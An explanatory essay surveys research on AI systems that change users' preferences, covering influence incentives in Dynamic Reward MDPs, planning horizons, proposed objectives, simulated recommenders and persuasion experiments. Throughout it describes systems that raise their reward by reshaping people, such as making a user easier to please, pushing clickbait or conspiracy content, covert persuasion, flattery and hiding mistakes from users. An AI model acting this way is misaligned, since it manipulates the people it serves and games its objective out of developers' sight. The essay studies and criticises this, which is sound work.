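Suppose Ana's assistant orders her lunch and earns a point each time she likes it. If her taste drifts for reasons unrelated to the lunches, the assistant can earn more only by keeping up with her. But if the lunches themselves shape her taste, it can also earn more by making her easier to please. Say the canteen often runs out of salad, so the assistant can satisfy a salad lover on 60% of days and a burger lover on 95%. Over 200 lunches, it would earn 120 points with a salad lover and 190 with a burger lover. If the assistant plans far enough ahead, its best policy is to turn Ana into a burger lover, whatever she thinks of the idea now.

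The developer might not notice that Ana's preferences were changing. The usual test for drift is whether predictions get worse on later data, but the predictions would get better as Ana settled on burgers.

### What counts as influence

In the Dynamic Reward MDP, a system's actions can change a person's cognitive state θ. Carroll and colleagues measure this influence against what would have happened without the system. They assume an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing, and consider the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through, ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …). They then define three terms:

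- The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over these sequences under inaction, P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
- A policy π influences the reward function if it leads to a different distribution, so that P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).
- An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences the reward function.

These definitions don't separate good influence from bad. They also count preventing a change as influence. If Ana would have a 30% chance of tiring of burgers without the assistant, and the assistant lowers it to 10%, the assistant has influenced her, even if her taste never changes.

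Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective can create an influence incentive even if the system gains nothing from changing people's preferences. They give the example of an objective that rewards only random behaviour, where that behaviour happens to alter people's preferences but the alteration adds nothing to the score. Other researchers use the term only when changing the person helps the system score higher. The broader definition also covers harmful side effects.

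### Why planning further ahead makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the real-time objective, which scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. It covers problems with finitely many states and no randomness. The person starts with preferences θ_old, and one action, which the system can reach, permanently changes them to θ_new.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average score per step when policy π starts from state s and preferences θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s′ the state just after the change. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

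r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

where ε is positive and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the person. If so, every best policy changes her once the horizon is long enough. In other words, if the system could satisfy the new preferences better on average than it could ever satisfy the old ones, it only has to plan far enough ahead for changing her to be optimal.

The proof has three steps:

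1. Construct a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action, takes it, and then follows π.
2. The steps before the change cost a fixed amount. Over a longer and longer horizon, their effect on the average shrinks to zero, so the constructed policy has the same long-run average as π has after the change.
3. Its total score therefore eventually exceeds that of any policy that leaves her alone, by more than ε times the number of steps. From then on, leaving her alone can't be best.

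(The published proof treats the alternatives as a finite set, which leaves out policies that depend on the time step. Those can beat the best long-run average by at most a fixed total, so the conclusion still holds.)

For example, suppose a user with her current tastes scores an app at 5 a day. Changing her tastes takes ten days, during which she scores it at 0, and afterwards she scores it at 6. Over H days, her scores total 5H if the app leaves her tastes alone and 6(H − 10) if it changes them, so an app that maximizes the total has an incentive to change them if it plans more than 60 days ahead. A smaller gain would still create this incentive, but only over a longer horizon. If the new score were 5.1, the app would have to plan more than 510 days ahead.

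The theorem assumes that scores are added up without discounting. With a discount factor γ per day and no end date, changing the user in the first example gives a higher total score only if 6γ¹⁰ > 5, which requires γ above 0.982, so heavier discounting works like a shorter horizon. The theorem also assumes that a 6 from the changed user is worth more than a 5 from the original one. It describes the best policy, which a training algorithm may never find.

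### Short horizons have incentives of their own

A designer might try to keep a system from changing users' preferences by making it plan only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues give clickbait as a counterexample. Such a system would recommend clickbait because it gets more engagement than news at first, but readers then lose faith in the recommendations and engage less with everything.

Suppose a trusting reader scores clickbait at 6 and news at 5. A day of clickbait permanently destroys her trust, after which she scores clickbait at 1 and news at 2. A one-step planner shows her clickbait on the first day because 6 is more than 5. Over ten days its total score is 6 + 9 · 2 = 24, while showing only news would have scored 50. A planner that looks two days ahead and makes a new plan each day always shows news. But a planner with a fixed ten-day horizon shows clickbait on the tenth day,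 since its objective doesn't include what happens afterwards.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons could make other strategies worthwhile, such as encouraging compulsive use, which takes time to develop. They note that a longer horizon encourages influence by making more kinds of it possible and by giving its gains more time to make up for early losses, but discourages it by bringing its delayed harms into the calculation.

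These effects can combine to make influence optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed problem, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by 1 at each step after that. Influence is impossible with a one-step horizon, worse than doing nothing for horizons of 2 to 5 steps, optimal from 6 to 15, and worse again from 16.

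It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developer regularly retrains it on the results. It chooses only the next video, but its prediction already includes what the viewer and the recommender will do afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions and a stable environment, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real platforms only roughly meet those conditions.

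### Four objectives meant to limit influence

The natural shifts objective judges each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system:

E[ Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

If, without the assistant, Ana would have a 70% chance of still preferring burgers next month and a 30% chance of preferring salad, these preferences get weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The assistant can't gain by changing the weights, because they describe what would happen without it, but it can still gain by changing Ana. Derek, the reluctant poet, would have kept his ambition if left alone, so an assistant with this objective pushes him into a life he comes to dislike. The clickbait reader would have stayed trusting, and a trusting reader scores clickbait higher, so the system keeps showing it to her long after she has stopped trusting it.

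The constrained real-time objective forbids influence outright:

maximise E[ Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] subject to P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

Under this objective, the system leaves Derek alone and shows the reader news. But θ includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes, and almost anything useful changes one of them. A language tutor would violate the objective if a pupil came to enjoy French. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the objective permits only inaction.

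The myopic objective maximises only the current step's score, E[ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]. It leads the system to choose clickbait and to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one. A chatbot that maximises approval of a single answer can still flatter the user or hide its mistakes. A myopic system also can't carry out plans whose benefits take time to appear, such as teaching someone a difficult skill.

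Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if nobody the person could become would object. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π when cognitive state θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for some. The test resembles Pettigrew's suggested condition for nudges, that people should endorse them both before and after being nudged. The test doesn't require a common scale for a person's different selves, because each self compares the policy only with inaction.

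ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the rule allows the system to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

For Bob, this rule permits only inaction. Over ten steps, the original Bob gives inaction a total of 100. He gives a policy that shows him conspiracy theories just once 9 · 10 − 100 = −10, which rules it out however much the Bob who believes them would gain. An assistant also couldn't urge a heavy drinker to stop if, while drinking, he would rather it kept quiet. Every reachable self has a veto, including selves that only manipulation could bring about, so a single objection can block a policy that all the person's other selves would welcome.

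### What doing nothing means

Three of these four objectives depend on the inaction policy, which is easy to define for a simulated agent but hard for a news feed, because a feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues list baselines that researchers have used, including posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, a different recommender, and no platform. In the clickbait example, they treat showing news as inaction, reasoning that a feed ranked by readers' votes would show news anyway, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

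The choice of baseline can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a user's interest in politics would rise by 10% with the recommender under test, rise by 10% with a chronological feed, and fall by 5% with no feed. The recommender has no influence compared with the chronological feed, but a good deal compared with no feed. The same problem arises with chatbots, because silence or a refusal can also affect what someone wants.

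### A simulated recommender

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties in a simulation, where they know everyone's preferences and can rerun events without the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes were represented as directions on a circle. Users tended to choose items that matched their tastes, and their tastes moved towards those they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage.

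The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. They scored the chosen items by users' current tastes, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under a baseline of random recommendations. They also trained a third recommender on the sum of these three scores.

| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, trained on all three |
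|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to one region of the circle, where they liked items they would originally have scored slightly below zero. The myopic recommender moved them the same way, but less. The third recommender mostly avoided this, but lost about 30% of the engagement.

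In these runs, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which a company couldn't safely do with real ones. The researchers therefore also used 7,500 simulated histories to train a model of how tastes change, and then used that model to train the recommenders. The third recommender still did much better than the ordinary one, with a combined score of 15.52 against 3.36.

The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would be rewarded for changing users' preferences, so the study shows that a recommender can learn to do this, but not that deployed recommenders have done so. The third recommender was trained on the combined score, so its high score is unsurprising.

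Most experiments on real platforms have measured something other than changes in preferences. *Constructive Alignment* recounts two examples. One altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users and changed the emotions they expressed. Another removed people's access to Facebook before the 2018 US election, which made them follow the news less, reduced polarisation and raised their reported well-being. These changes in mood, attention and attitude might not involve any change in what people want for its own sake.

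### Experiments with conversational AI

Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots measure opinions, which mix beliefs and preferences. Someone who comes to support a tax after learning that it would cut pollution may have undergone only a derived preference change, in which a new belief changes their view of the tax but not how much they care about pollution.

Such effects vary widely in how long they last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a language model for nine minutes on average, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 at follow-up, and that of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI also persuaded people to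 give more real money to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. If the conversations had made people more generous in general, that decision would probably have shown some effect.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a test of repeated exposure, researchers randomly assigned 1,422 of 3,160 participants to an assistant that would covertly argue for one side on universal basic income. But only 44% of them had a conversation in which it did so, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per participant. A five-point shift among the people who had these conversations would have moved the whole group's average by only 2.2 points. The result is reassuring about occasional persuasion, but it is weak evidence about an assistant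 that steers every conversation.

Two experiments measured values instead. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. Before writing the second piece of advice, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed AI-written response. The discussions moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

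Teng, Zhong and colleagues reported a longer effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Their 53 participants rated the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among those who returned two weeks later, ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 at follow-up. Ratings it had tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though only 26 people had any ratings low enough to include. Ratings of acts participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

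High and low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and the comparison ratings averaged about 5.5, which left them little room to show the same drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for the change in ratings. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been a simpler safeguard. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently, which is another reason to doubt that their underlying values had changed.

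The studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* come closest to measuring what people want. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, even people who had asked for a human shifted towards choosing an AI. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

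This shift has lasted longer than a single sitting, but it could still be derived from a change in beliefs. Before the five-minute conversations, participants on average expected less emotional support from an AI than from a human. If the AI was more supportive than they expected, they may have wanted the same kind of support all along and changed their minds about where to find it. The AI in the five-minute experiments was told only to be supportive and empathetic, so a system can influence preferences without an incentive to do so. A company that optimised for use would have a reason to strengthen the effect.

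### Legitimate and illegitimate change

None of these measurements settles whether a change was acceptable. In *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that changes in values are normal and often unavoidable. People replace values, as when someone becomes a vegetarian out of a new concern for animals. They also add values or refine them, as when someone who thought honesty meant not telling lies comes to think it also means not misleading people. Nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they couldn't already have had values about.

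Ammann then distinguishes legitimate value changes from illegitimate ones by how they come about, not by whether the new values are good. The main criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the difference. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley's recommender keeps suggesting videos about jazz until Finley is obsessed with it. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's is somewhere in between, because Finley could have stopped watching but didn't set out to change, and the recommender's design served a company's interests.

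The objectives above can't make this distinction. If Daniel and Elsa had the same tastes before and after, and scored everything the same way, a Dynamic Reward MDP could represent them identically. A ban on influence would stop an assistant from helping Daniel choose records, even though he asked for that help.

Self-determination is a matter of degree, and some good changes don't meet the criterion. A treatment for addiction may work only if the patient can't leave halfway through. If the patient's advance consent counts as self-determination, Elsa's decision to join the cult might count too, unless she didn't know what it would do to her. The criterion must therefore specify how much people need to understand before they agree to a change.

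### Governing how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, starts from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so designers should govern how they do it. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how it may change her. Besides the reflective endorsement already described, there are four:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, added up over time.
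- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences move from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- Epistemic integrity requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences don't grow, on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

An epistemic integrity constraint distinguishes two cases that are mathematically identical in Carroll and colleagues' model. A system that converts Bob gives him false beliefs, while one that nudges Diana to get off the sofa doesn't. But the constraint covers only factual errors, so it doesn't apply to Elsa's love of jazz.

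The formula for bounded influence shows how much work remains. With π as the system's policy and π₀ as the baseline, the gap at time t is

Δₜ = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

where d is a measure of distance. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max. The paper presents δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so a sudden jump of that size is allowed. A lasting change also uses up the budget for as long as it lasts. If B is 50, a permanent shift of 1 exhausts it after 50 steps, even if the person is happy with it.

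The gap is also only a difference between averages, so a system equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme could leave her average position unchanged and pass the test. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this because it compares whole distributions.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, leaving open how to measure the layers of preference, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline instead of no intervention. They also criticise ParetoUD for defaulting to inaction, and point out that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

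### Steering people towards better preferences

If a system is allowed to improve on how someone's preferences would otherwise change, somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. The objection is that this is paternalistic, even if the decision is correct. Diana, tired on her sofa, may have every right to be left there. If the system makes her want to exercise, it also removes the preference that would have led her to object.

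Kanwal and Tran can reply that leaving people alone isn't neutral either. Schools deliberately teach children to value fairness, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. A feed shapes tastes whichever posts it shows. But a designer doesn't gain the right to choose how people's preferences change just because the system can't avoid influencing them. A school answers to parents and voters, and pupils can argue with their teachers. An AI company may be the only party that knows what its system is steering people towards, and it usually profits from some preferences more than others.

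Asking first would avoid part of the problem. Diana could decide on a good day whether she wants nudges on bad ones, and could cancel them at any time. This respects self-determination without ruling out every change, and it would let an assistant help Daniel with jazz. It doesn't help people who would welcome a change but never think to ask for it, and a system that offers them suggestions has already begun to influence what they want.
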